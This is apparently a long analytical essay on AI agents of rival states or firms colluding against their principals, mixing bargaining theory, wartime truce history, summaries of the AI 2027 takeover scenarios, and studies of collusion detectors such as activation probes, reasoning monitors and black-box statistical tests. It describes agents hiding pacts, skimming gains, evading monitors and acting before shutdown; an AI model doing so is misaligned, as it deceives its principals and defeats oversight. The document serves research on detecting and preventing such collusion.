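Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Because war destroys 0.2 of the total value, any split that gives A more than 0.5 and less than 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p and war costs the sides c_A and c_B, both prefer peace when A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

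The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with territory and that the states can divide the prize. Fearon thinks few disputes are indivisible, because states can offer money, bring in other issues or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize can't be divided.

Now suppose that each state sends an AI agent to negotiate. The agents agree to give A 0.5 and B 0.3, and keep 0.2 for themselves, perhaps as computing capacity, control of a weapons programme or freedom from inspection. This collusion against the principals prevents war, but leaves neither state better off than if it had fought, because the agents keep the whole saving.

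Neither state would necessarily notice that 0.2 is missing. A has 0.5 and may assume that B has the other half. B has 0.3 and may assume that A bargained hard and got 0.7. They would have to compare their shares to find out, and hostile states seldom share their accounts with each other.

If the agents kept more than 0.2, at least one state would do better to fight. Even at 0.2, A would prefer war if its chance of winning rose by one percentage point, so careful agents would leave each side a margin. The agents also have to compete with human diplomats. If diplomats would reach a settlement four times in five, their failures would waste 0.04 on average. If the agents kept more than that, at least one state would have a reason to dismiss them, provided it knew how much they were taking and could manage without them.

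The more destructive war is, the more the agents can keep for themselves. If each side would lose 0.3 by fighting instead of 0.1, the agents could keep up to 0.6 before either state preferred war. Agents that profit from what peace saves therefore have a reason to exaggerate how destructive war would be.

### What AI negotiators could fix or make worse

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might miss a deal that both prefer to war. One is private information, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 but B puts its own at 0.7. A now wants at least 0.5 and B at least 0.6, which together are more than the territory is worth. Fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds, so in Fearon's account the disagreement must come from something that only one side knows.

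His example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia believed that Japan wouldn't dare attack, and refused to compromise. Japan couldn't simply announce its strength, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

More communication doesn't remove this problem. In one of Fearon's models, state A makes a single demand of state B without knowing how bad a war would be for B. Letting B send a message first doesn't change the demand or the risk of war, because B wants to seem ready to fight whether or not it is. AI agents that exchanged thousands of messages a second would face the same incentive. They could help more by checking facts without revealing them. For instance, both states could let a sealed program examine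 their forces, report each side's odds of winning and delete everything else. The program would have to collect the data itself, because the states could lie to it.

The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. Let the same territory yield 1 a year, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, and let war reduce each side's payoff by 1. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Suppose everyone knows that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.7 next year. A can then offer B only what B would get by fighting next year, which is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, or 1.8 in today's terms. Even if A gives B all of this year's yield, B gets only 2.8 by waiting, so it attacks. B has this reason to attack even if A would never invade, because A cannot commit to keeping its terms moderate once it is stronger.

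Powell attributes several failures of this kind to large, rapid shifts in power. AI could make such shifts more common by speeding up weapons research, so that a state gains in one year a lead that used to take ten. It could also supply the missing commitment. B could believe A's promise if software that obeyed the treaty, and that neither state could alter alone, controlled both sides' weapons. The states would still have to establish that the software ran everywhere and worked as intended. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, and they make verification a key part of it because the parties don't trust each other. If AI agents did the verifying, a pact between those agents could defeat the treaty.

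Speed creates a further danger when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.5 if B did, and war would do each side damage equal to 0.1 of the value of what they dispute. A would then attack unless it was given at least 0.65 of the disputed value, and B unless it was given at least 0.4. These shares add up to 1.05, so no split is safe. This happens whenever the gap between the two probabilities exceeds the combined damage. Fearon doubts that this alone has started many wars, and notes that the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same military technology. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of splits that both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve. AI-run cyberattacks that disabled an opponent's defences within minutes would narrow that range further, and would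 leave people little time to check whether an alarm was real.

Keeping a pact secret adds risks. If the agents that control both sides' missiles have agreed not to fire, a leader who doesn't know this may reject a reasonable offer because they expect the missiles to work. Such mistakes about military strength can lead to war, which the states could still fight with their other forces.

Discovery of the pact may be even more dangerous. If A's leaders found that their agents had been dealing with B's, they might well conclude that B's government had planned it as sabotage. Switching the agents off would weaken A until it had replacements, which would tempt B to attack. A might therefore attack before shutting its agents down, using whatever forces people still controlled. Agents that expected this would have reason to act before anyone discovered them.

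### Negotiators with different stakes

Fearon treats each state as a single actor and deliberately sets aside leaders who gain from war while others bear the losses. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) studies those leaders. It measures a leader's bias as their share of the gains from war divided by their share of what the country puts at risk. A leader who holds 1% of the country's wealth and would get 3% of the spoils has a bias of 3. A leader whose two shares are equal has a bias of 1.

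In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. On average, a country gains 20 from the chance of winning and loses 30 from the costs of war and the chance of defeat. A leader attacks if 20 times their bias is more than 30, so any bias above 1.5 leads to an attack. An unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other has a bias of 1, a payment of exactly 10 prevents war. If both have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent it.

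Two unbiased leaders never go to war in this model if they can pay each other and the receiver can commit to keeping the peace. Yet citizens may prefer a biased leader, because their country is then paid 10 without fighting. This choice is risky because they make it before they know how much a war would yield. If the winner would take 60 instead of 40, a leader with a bias of 3 would demand about 17 to stay at peace. The other country would not pay that much, and war would follow.

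A state can make an AI negotiator aggressive by rewriting its instructions, which is easier than replacing a president. Both sides could do this, each hoping that the other would make concessions. An agent could also have the opposite bias, for example if it gives too much weight to losing its own data centres. By the same arithmetic, an agent with a bias of 0.5 would concede up to 20 to avoid a war in which its country would lose 10 on average. It would keep the peace without a pact or a bribe, but by giving away too much.

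Without an enforceable treaty, a larger payment can also be more dangerous than a smaller one. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which a payment of 8 prevents war but a payment of 10 doesn't, because the extra 2 shifts the balance of power enough to make an attack worthwhile. Early peace is also weak evidence that peace will last. Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extend the model to long-serving leaders and find that war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay.

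### Soldiers who made their own peace

The best-documented pact between the agents of warring states arose in the trenches of the First World War. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* describes it, drawing on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of diaries and letters from soldiers in nearly every British division. The high commands wanted constant attacks, and the Allies in particular reckoned that equal losses would exhaust Germany first. But the battalions that faced each other for weeks across 100 to 400 yards wanted to survive, and many stopped trying to kill each other, an arrangement the soldiers called "live and let live".

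Commanders easily suppressed open truces by court-martialling soldiers and punishing whole battalions. The soldiers then found ways to keep the peace while appearing to fight. One British gun fired at the same spot at seven every evening, so reliably that some Germans crawled out to watch. The shelling looked like aggression to headquarters, but the enemy knew it was harmless. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no-man's-land. Soldiers also enforced the arrangement. Snipers showed their skill by shooting holes in cottage walls, and soldiers commonly fired back two or three shots for each one that broke the understanding.

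The truces collapsed when the commanders ordered raids on enemy trenches by groups of 10 to 200 men. Nobody could fake a raid, because a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. The British command ordered the raids mainly to show the French that it was doing its part, and hadn't designed them to end the truces.

Axelrod treats the truces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Joanne Gowa argued in 1986 that this misapplies the theory, and the statistician Andrew Gelman argues the same in Good Authority. If shooting endangers a soldier and gains him little, he may prefer to hold his fire whatever the enemy does. The truces would then be weaker evidence that enemies can enforce a pact, though the threefold retaliation suggests some enforcement. The disagreement doesn't affect the finding that soldiers on both sides deceived their own commanders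 to serve a shared interest.

The soldiers' pact saved lives in the quiet sectors but did not settle the dispute between the states, because the soldiers had no say over what the war was about. When headquarters ordered a major battle, they fought. AI agents with authority to negotiate could do more, but they may lack the soldiers' motive of staying alive. A program that controls drones doesn't die when one is shot down, so it would need some other reason for restraint, such as the reluctance to do harm that might explain why models protect their peers.

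### Captains who lived by war

In Renaissance Italy, states hired mercenary captains, the condottieri, to fight for them. Machiavelli accused these captains of staging nearly bloodless battles. If he was right, the captains were a clear case of rival agents colluding against the states that paid them.

Historians have good reasons to doubt Machiavelli, who claimed that only one man died at the battle of Anghiari, trodden on by a horse. Strange History (2014), a history blog, cites evidence of some 900 deaths and notes that Machiavelli was arguing for citizen militias, so low casualties among mercenaries suited his case. Kennedy (2006), in *Rethinking the Role of the Condottieri on the Bloodless and Bloody Battlefields*, finds that casualty rates in condottieri battles could exceed 25%. Machiavelli's contempt for the mercenary captains wasn't absolute. *Machiavelli’s Art of War* describes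 how he made one of them, Fabrizio Colonna, the chief spokesman for his military ideas.

The captains' incentives are less in doubt than their conduct in battle. Kennedy accepts that they had an interest in war and even in prolonging it, and reports the argument that they cared more about military spending than about carnage. Even without a pact, two captains could each avoid a decisive victory for their own reasons, and their employers would still pay for another season. AI agents whose budgets rise with international tension would have a similar incentive to avoid both a settlement and a victory.

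If two states' AI systems agreed to hold back against each other, both states would also be vulnerable to a third, whose forces would not be bound by the agreement and could exploit it. Something similar may have happened when France invaded Italy in 1494. The French army fought in what *The Romagna campaign of 1494* calls the "continental" way and won the first major encounter. According to the paper, scholars have blamed either the state of Italian armies or the disunity of Italian politics, so the defeat doesn't prove that the Italian captains had been going easy on each other.

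### American and Chinese systems in fiction

The best-known account of a pact between rival states' AI systems is fictional. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the American company OpenBrain and its Chinese competitor DeepCent have both built superhuman systems with goals their developers never intended. In 2028 the systems agree to support each other against humans. Each gains factories, robots and independence by warning its own country's military about the other's new weapons. Like the captains, the systems have an interest in military spending, but they are also building up the means to take over.

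In 2029 the systems propose a peace deal under which both countries replace their AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to pursue the flourishing of both nations, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two original systems' goals. It waits until mid-2030 and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the scenario, such a successor could make an honest treaty binding because, as the replacement proceeds, more of each country's infrastructure runs on software that enforces the treaty. A government that cheats when the replacement is 30% complete must fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as its rival. This would solve much of the commitment problem, but only if the designers can reliably build a system whose goals match the treaty's terms. The designers would also control the treaty, and in the scenario they are the two AI systems.

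Their own pact is harder to explain. They make it in 2028, well before Consensus-1 exists to enforce it, when the American system is already much more capable than the Chinese one. If that lead is growing, the American system should be tempted to wait and take everything, and the Chinese system should fear whatever terms come later. The scenario attributes the pact to the systems not wanting to have to fight each other, but most states that end up at war don't want to fight either.

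AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same project, describes a more structured bargain. Two disloyal systems, the escaped American Agent-4 and the Chinese Deep-2, stir up international tension in the hope of taking over, but put their chance of success at only 10%. They offer a deal to Elara-3, a system loyal to the United States. Deep-2 would get 50% of outer space, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would manage the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The two disloyal systems would leave Earth alone.

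Elara-3 reports all of this to the White House. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about an arms treaty and hide the rest. China's leaders later lose power. Elara-3 accepts less than its side's strength would justify because, like the people it represents, it wants to avoid deaths and dislikes risk. The other two care little about deaths or risk. They resemble Jackson and Morelli's biased leaders, who collect a payment because they would lose less in a war.

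Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the upheaval and the treaty a bit too fast and the outcome a bit too optimistic. He writes that the United States might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war. He still takes the story seriously because similar events often come up in the project's tabletop exercises. He also admits a flaw in the other ending of *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 doesn't resist being shut down.

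A reader's comment on the AI Futures site disputes the assumption that Consensus-1 would be an impartial arbiter and that people would remain in charge. In the forum discussion of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, one participant expects Consensus-1 to enforce property rights with a robotic police force. This gives the objection some weight, because governments would have little control over an arbiter that ran on most of the world's AI chips and also commanded the police.

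Both scenarios are useful for working out what a pact would involve, but they are not evidence that one is likely. The tabletop exercises add little evidence, since they mainly record what participants expect AI systems to do.

### Four possible outcomes

Peace between two states is a poor measure of whether their agents have served them, because all four of these outcomes can begin with it.

| Outcome | Who pays | What it requires |
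|---|---|---|
| Peace that benefits the principals | Neither state, compared with war | Loyal agents, a deal that both states prefer to war, and some way to verify claims and enforce promises |
| Peace whose gains the agents keep | Both states, which lose the saving from peace | Disloyal agents that want something they can keep, and states that can't compare their shares or easily replace the agents |
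| A joint move against a third party | The third country | Spoils worth more than the cost of taking them, and a division that both states will respect; the agents can be loyal |
| A joint move against humans | People in both states and elsewhere | Disloyal agents on both sides, control of force that people can't switch off, and enough trust between the agents to share the result |

Only the second and fourth outcomes require agents that betray their principals; the third can follow from ordinary diplomacy. In the earlier example, A wanted at least 0.5 of the territory and B wanted at least 0.6, which left a gap of 0.1. If the two could take land worth 0.3 from a weak neighbour at a combined cost of 0.1, they would have enough to satisfy both. Loyal agents that searched widely for a settlement might find this one, and both governments might welcome it. Such a deal would redirect the war to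 the neighbour without any collusion against the two states.

Human negotiators have made similar deals. Fearon describes "compensation" in European diplomacy, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland, and less than two years later Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Land taken from a third country can change the balance of power between the partners, so each has reason to fear that the other will use its share to press for more. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them this way. AI agents would therefore need a way to enforce the division as well as to agree on it.

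Jackson and Morelli find that the incentive to form alliances depends on how strongly extra resources affect the chance of winning. If extra resources make little difference, countries have no reason to join forces. If a small advantage is almost decisive, both offensive and defensive alliances can be worthwhile. A third country threatened by a pact between two states' AI systems might therefore find partners of its own, but it would have less time to do so if the pact was secret and the attack was fast.

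The fourth outcome demands the most of the agents, and it has to be worth more to them than a quiet share of the gains from peace. If they can keep 0.2 for certain, a gamble that yields everything or nothing is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time, assuming they value resources in proportion to the amount. At the 10% that Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate, they should settle, as they do in *AI 2027*. This suggests that agents with something to lose from a failed takeover are safer than agents with nothing to lose. But the calculation can change if they keep computing capacity or control of weapons, because each year of peace then improves their odds of a successful takeover. In the story, the months between the treaty and the attack bring cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and most people conclude that the systems are on their side.

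## Can collusion be detected when no one can inspect both sides?

Prices and bids can show that two agents' behaviour is linked, but they seldom show why. The better evidence is in the agents' instructions, reasoning and internal activations, but a firm can examine those only for its own agent. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) calls this obstacle structural, because it remains even if the colluders are not especially clever. A monitor sees only the messages, tool calls and timing of a rival's agent, and often not all of those.

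Who is willing to help detect collusion depends on the kind of collusion. Two firms might compare records if their agents are working against them. But if the agents are keeping prices high for their firms' benefit, the buyer, the platform or a regulator has to detect it.

### Prices and bids

Economists use screens, which are statistical tests on prices or bids, to look for cartels. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, suggest checking whether prices stay above the competitive level, or whether margins are higher in more concentrated markets. Both tests need market-wide data, and neither necessarily shows which agent is responsible.

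A price screen also depends on knowing the competitive price. In the two-seller pricing game described earlier, patient agents settled at 1.80 when the competitive price was 1.47. But 1.80 would be the competitive price if each unit cost 1.38 to make instead of 1. An outsider who can't verify the sellers' costs therefore can't tell whether a price of 1.80 reflects collusion or higher costs.

An investigator can test bids for collusion without a benchmark price. The two hauliers in the first section each bid $100,000, $102,000, $108,000 or $110,000. If they bid independently, their bids fall in the same pair, either the lower two amounts or the upper two, in half of all weeks. When they collude, this happens every week. Independent bids would match this way for ten weeks in a row with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. Anyone who holds both firms' records can find the pattern.

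The hauliers might answer that they both bid high when diesel is expensive. The investigator then has to compare weeks with similar costs. Suppose that honest hauliers each choose at random between $100,000 and $102,000 when diesel is cheap, and between $108,000 and $110,000 when it is expensive. They would tie half the time, so their chance of going ten weeks without a tie would again be 1 in 1,024. The colluders never tie, because one of them has to lose. Fuel costs explain why their bids rise together but not why they always differ. However, the hauliers could arrange an occasional tie, which would weaken the evidence at little cost to them.

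Tacit collusion on high prices is harder to spot, because competing sellers with the same costs and customers also charge similar prices and follow each other's cuts. Colluding sellers differ from competing ones in how they would respond to a price cut that nobody has made yet.

Lee and Park propose testing an agent against hypothetical moves by its competitor. A regulator could give one firm's agent a simulated history in which the rival undercuts it, and see whether the agent cuts its price further than its own immediate profit would justify. This test needs access to only one side, but it takes more computing than a price screen, and an agent that recognises the test may behave differently.

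### What the agents do and say to each other

An auditor who has records of both actions and messages can check whether agents do what they discuss. *Colosseum* does this for teams that share a task, such as transferring hospital patients or dividing up software jobs. The task has a known scoring rule, so the auditor can calculate the best result the team could have achieved and treat the shortfall as a loss.

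A second measure tests whether a coalition does better than the other agents. The auditor works out how many more points each agent could have earned by changing only its own action. If coalition members missed 2 points on average and the other agents missed 8, the coalition's advantage is 6. Separately, a language model reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

The researchers tested 19 models by giving two agents on each team a secret channel. When they told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the pair's advantage was higher than in teams without the channel in 15 models. The message score also rose by at least one point in 15 models. Without that instruction, the advantage rose in 11 models and the message score in only two. Eleven out of 19 is weak evidence that the channel alone caused collusion. If the channel had no effect and a rise was as likely as a fall,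 11 or more models would show a rise about a third of the time.

The two measures often gave different results. Some agents planned to collude but often chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while sending messages that the judge rated harmless. Across the 19 models, higher message scores were weakly correlated with lower advantages. A monitor that read only messages would therefore flag some agents that had done no damage and miss others that had.

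Measuring the total damage isn't enough to detect collusion either. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to enrich themselves without reducing the overall result. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually gained an advantage, while the team's total loss stayed near its normal level. Only comparing members with non-members revealed the collusion, and *Colosseum* assumes that the auditor already knows who the members are.

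Rival firms also have no shared task with a best possible score. In the hauliers' case, one could measure the buyer's overpayment instead of the team's loss, but this requires knowing the competitive price, which price screens lack.

Sometimes the messages contain almost no evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees that talked for four rounds and then voted. In 57% of attempts at collusion, no colluder argued publicly for the coalition's preferred option before the vote. Even a monitor that knew every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts with false alarms limited to 1%. Rose and colleagues used a blackjack game in which agents signal the card count through table talk. Claude models acting as judges couldn't tell colluding games from honest ones without examples to learn from. After seeing examples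 of collusion from a different task, Claude Sonnet still caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

### What the agents write to themselves

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a firm may be able to read its own agent's reasoning. Lee and Park tested whether this text would reveal collusion in the pricing game. They tested nine models in games with two sellers and eight of those models in games with three.

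They compared the agents' reasoning with their behaviour in two ways. First, they listed the causes an agent mentioned, such as its rival's price, and checked whether those causes statistically predicted its behaviour. Second, they compared how often the agent sounded competitive or cooperative with how often it priced that way. The table shows the four models that earned profits above the competitive level. Its last column gives the match between stated and actual causes, where 1 is perfect.

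| Model | Share of extra monopoly profit, two sellers | Share of extra monopoly profit, three sellers | Match between stated and actual causes, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 36% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 27% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 19% | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 10% | 0.89 |

The other five models earned less than they would have under competition, and their match ranged from 0.67 to 0.86. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what drove the prices but still priced above the competitive level, so an accurate account did not indicate competitive pricing.

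Lee and Park conclude that monitoring reasoning can't be a safeguard by itself, but their results show that it can be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, wrote that it intended to cooperate and then did so, and a reader looking for such statements would have caught it. The results did not support the idea that colluders would give themselves away by misdescribing their own behaviour. A reader would more likely miss Mistral 7B, whose reasoning contained no cooperative language, though its prices were only modestly profitable.

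Nine models are too few to rule out a relationship between accurate reasoning and collusion, and individual runs varied widely. The measure of cooperation is also crude because it counts a price as cooperative only if it is clearly above the rival's last price, so two sellers that both stay at the monopoly price count as neutral.

Even a reliable reading of the text would mainly help an owner who wants to know whether its agent is colluding. A firm that profits from high prices has little reason to report what its agent wrote. If the firm trains the agent not to mention cooperation, the agent may stop mentioning it but continue the same pricing, much as the loan model described earlier stopped mentioning nationality but still used it.

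### Reading the activations

A white-box detector reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Rose and colleagues built one for groups of agents, along with a set of tests called NARCBench. In the basic test, four agents form a committee and vote between two options. In half of the runs, two of them have a private channel for planning and instructions to push the worse option.

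The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the colluders' activations from those of honest agents. The probe gives each agent a score, and a rule combines the agents' scores into one for the group. One rule uses only the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.85. No rule worked best on every model and task.

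Rose and colleagues mostly report how often a randomly chosen colluding group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. On each of four open-weight models, the best rule reached 0.99 or 1.00 in the blackjack game, although the probe was trained only on committees.

The detector did worse on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and share-price manipulation. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best rule caught 38% of colluding groups in the model the researchers examined in detail. The 1% is uncertain because these tests contained only 36 honest runs, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8%.

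Mohsin and Rahman argue that such probes mostly detect the instruction to collude. In the basic NARCBench test, every colluder had received that instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed without detecting anything about the agents' decisions. When Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused, Rose and colleagues' probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe scored 1.00, but fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

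They also found that the timing of the test can inflate the results. A rule that only checked who had voted for the coalition's option scored 0.99 after the vote but could detect nothing before it, when a warning would have been more useful.

Agents' activations contain some information about whether they will collude. When Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude, a probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. As a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. In another test, they trained the collusive goal into the model's parameters instead of stating it in a prompt, and the probes separated those agents from honest ones almost perfectly, though they may have detected some other trace of the extra training.

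Collusion that develops without instructions is the most relevant kind for a firm worried about its agent's loyalty, but the results on detecting it are weak. Rose and colleagues tested their detector on the game in which paired agents approve each other's work without checking it. The agents colluded in 229 of 480 rounds and stated the coordination explicitly in only two of those. The best detection rule scored 0.73, the second-best scored 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing. The researchers are not sure whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

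All of these tests also let one monitor read every agent's activations, which rival firms would not normally allow. Ghanem suggests that firms could provide limited, audited access to the activations. If both firms rent their models from a company that also runs the agents, that company might already be able to read both sides. It would still need its customers' permission, and firms that gain from a cartel have no reason to give it. If the models come from two developers, each would need its own probe, and someone would have to make the scores comparable.

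### A detector for agents with different owners

Ghanem proposes a black-box detector that uses only what agents do in public. Ghanem states that the paper's results tables contain illustrative placeholders, not measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

The detector's main signal is statistical dependence between what an agent writes and what happens afterwards. Suppose a haulier's agent begins half of its messages with a greeting, and the other haulier wins 90% of the weeks with a greeting and 10% of the weeks without one. The greeting then carries 0.53 bits of information about the winner, where 1 bit would predict the winner with certainty and 0 bits would be no help in predicting it. The detector doesn't need to know the code in advance, but it does need to allow for ordinary dependence, because an honest low bid also predicts who will win.

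Small samples produce some apparent dependence by chance, so the detector shuffles the agents' identities many times and recalculates the dependence each time. If the real figure is 0.30 and the shuffled ones average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the real figure is four standard deviations above that average. This comparison assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but a haulier with a depot next to the buyer may win more often and also write differently without colluding.

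The detector also looks for unusual wording and for patterns in the timing of messages and the use of tools, such as the order in which agents query a database. An agent that disguises its wording may still be detectable from its timing. The detector combines the signals into a score and compares it with a threshold set from honest auctions. If the threshold is higher than 99% of honest scores, about 1% of new honest cases will set off a false alarm, provided they resemble the old ones.

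That condition is hard to meet. When Mohsin and Rahman changed the wording of the prompts, their monitor exceeded its false-alarm limit until they adjusted it. A real platform may also have no auctions it knows to be honest. If some of the pairs used to set the threshold were colluding, the threshold would be too high, and the detector would miss similar pairs.

Ghanem plans to test the detector against agents that know how it works and keep changing their secret code to evade it. This is a better test than using agents with a fixed code, which a detector can learn. But agents may also coordinate through true, ordinary statements, for instance by choosing whether to mention a strength or a weakness first. Ghanem expects this to be the hardest case.

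A buyer can test for one kind of dependence without help from its suppliers. It could tell its purchasing agent that the price ceiling is $100,000 in half of a set of similar tenders and $120,000 in the other half, chosen at random. The suppliers shouldn't know which is which, so their opening bids should be the same on average. If the bids are higher when the ceiling is higher, information about the ceiling is leaking. The buyer still wouldn't know whether its agent had leaked the figure deliberately, carelessly or because a supplier's agent had tricked it.

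### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate test can flag more innocent pairs of agents than guilty ones if collusion is rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 pairs, of which 1% are colluding, using a test that catches 90% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The test would flag 90 of the 100 colluding pairs and 99 of the 9,900 innocent pairs, so a flagged pair would be slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

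The table shows how the result changes with the test and the amount of collusion. The second row uses the 38% detection rate from the harder NARCBench tasks.

| Pairs colluding | Colluders caught | False-alarm rate | Guilty pairs flagged | Innocent pairs flagged | Flagged pairs that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 38% | 1% | 38 | 99 | 28% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
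| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few colluders, because a detector that caught every colluding pair in the first row would still flag 99 innocent pairs.

A platform with 142 agents has about 10,000 possible pairs and 467,000 possible groups of three. Testing every group of three at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce thousands of false accusations, even if no agents were colluding.

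Repeating the test creates a similar problem. If a platform tested each honest pair every week and the errors were independent, 41% of honest pairs would trigger at least one false alarm within a year. Rose and colleagues describe a way to limit false alarms by accumulating evidence, though they have not yet tested it on a large scale. The monitor starts with a score of 1. Each week, it multiplies the score by how many times more likely that week's data are under collusion than under honest behaviour, and it raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. An honest pair has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering an alarm.

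For the hauliers, each week without identical bids would double the score, because colluders always avoid a tie and honest firms avoid one only half the time. Seven such weeks in a row would take the score past 100, and a single tie would reduce it to zero. The guarantee depends on the assumption that honest firms tie half the time. If honest hauliers rarely made identical bids for some other reason, the monitor would accuse many of them.

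A second test can also help separate guilty pairs from innocent ones. If a platform ran an equally accurate test on the 189 flagged pairs, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 81 guilty pairs and about one innocent pair. The platform could therefore screen bids with a simple test first and reserve more demanding checks for the pairs it flags. But the errors may not be independent, because two honest firms with the same model and the same suppliers might look suspicious on both tests.

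### What pooled logs and a platform operator would add

A platform operator can't read the bidders' models, but it can see what both sides do on the platform. It has every bid, winning or losing, the exact time of each action, and any messages sent through its system. These records are enough to run the test of independent bids, which neither haulier could run from its own records.

Connecting events that look harmless separately can reveal collusion. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which several copies of a model divided an attack between them. Monitors that examined one copy at a time missed it unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. Ghanem warns that agents could spread a signal over many sessions, and suggests giving each agent a stable identifier so that the operator can analyse its sessions together.

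Ghanem's mathematics shows how much this could matter. Write ε for how far the colluders' visible behaviour differs from honest behaviour, measured by relative entropy in natural units, and α for the false-alarm rate. No black-box test can catch a larger share of colluders than

α + √(ε/2).

If ε is 0.005 for a single round and α is 1%, the limit is 6%. Over 100 independent rounds, ε adds up to 0.5, and the limit rises to 51%. An operator that saw only a quarter of the messages would have a limit of 26%. An actual detector could do much worse than these limits.

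An operator can intervene as well as watch, for example by delaying messages at random to see whether the bids become less coordinated. If they do, the messages or their timing probably mattered. This test gives stronger evidence than a correlation in old records. If the bids stay coordinated, the agents may be using another channel or responding to the same market conditions.

Rival firms could instead pool their own logs, which might include their agents' instructions and written reasoning. This would help most when both firms suspect their agents of disloyalty. But it would give each firm the other's prices and plans, and Keppo and colleagues found that language-model sellers charged more when both could see past prices. An independent auditor could hold the logs so that neither firm saw the other's. Ghanem lists detecting collusion in encrypted or hashed records as future work. An arrangement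 that the firms' staff had made in person would not appear in the logs, though the bids might still show its effects.

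## What can principals and regulators do to prevent it?

A firm can usually change how its own agent behaves, but it has little reason to if collusion raises its profits. Platforms and regulators have more reason to act but less control over the agents, and competition law covers only some of the conduct. The measures that have worked best in experiments change what agents earn or whom they compete with.

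### Telling an agent not to collude

The easiest measure is to tell agents in the prompt not to collude. Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to pairs of GPT-5-mini sellers, without explaining how to follow it, and ran each kind of pair five times. When both agents were patient, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, which is almost the cost of production and well below the competitive price of 1.47. Only the pairs with unequal data priced close to the competitive level, at 1.44.

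At a price of 1.04, each seller earns about 2 for every 100 potential customers, compared with 22 at the competitive price. A firm that gave this instruction would lose most of its competitive profit as well as the gains from collusion. The model's myopic agents charged about 1.05 without the instruction, so the instruction may have made the patient agents price badly instead of teaching them to compete. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that firms would have an incentive to give the instruction or that an enforcer could check whether they had.

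In another experiment, a ban on collusion had no reliable effect overall. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that chose how much of two products to make, some of which received a notice prohibiting collusion, market division and holding back output. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher for collusion with the notice than without it. The obvious way to obey a ban in a pricing game is to charge less, but these agents had to maximise profit without specialising, even though each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The conflict between those instructions may explain why the ban did so little.

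Garra compared a milder message, which warned that the market was being monitored, with two measures that changed the market itself. The sellers were pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents given either of the two wordings from Fish and colleagues' experiment. Garra ran each combination seven times.

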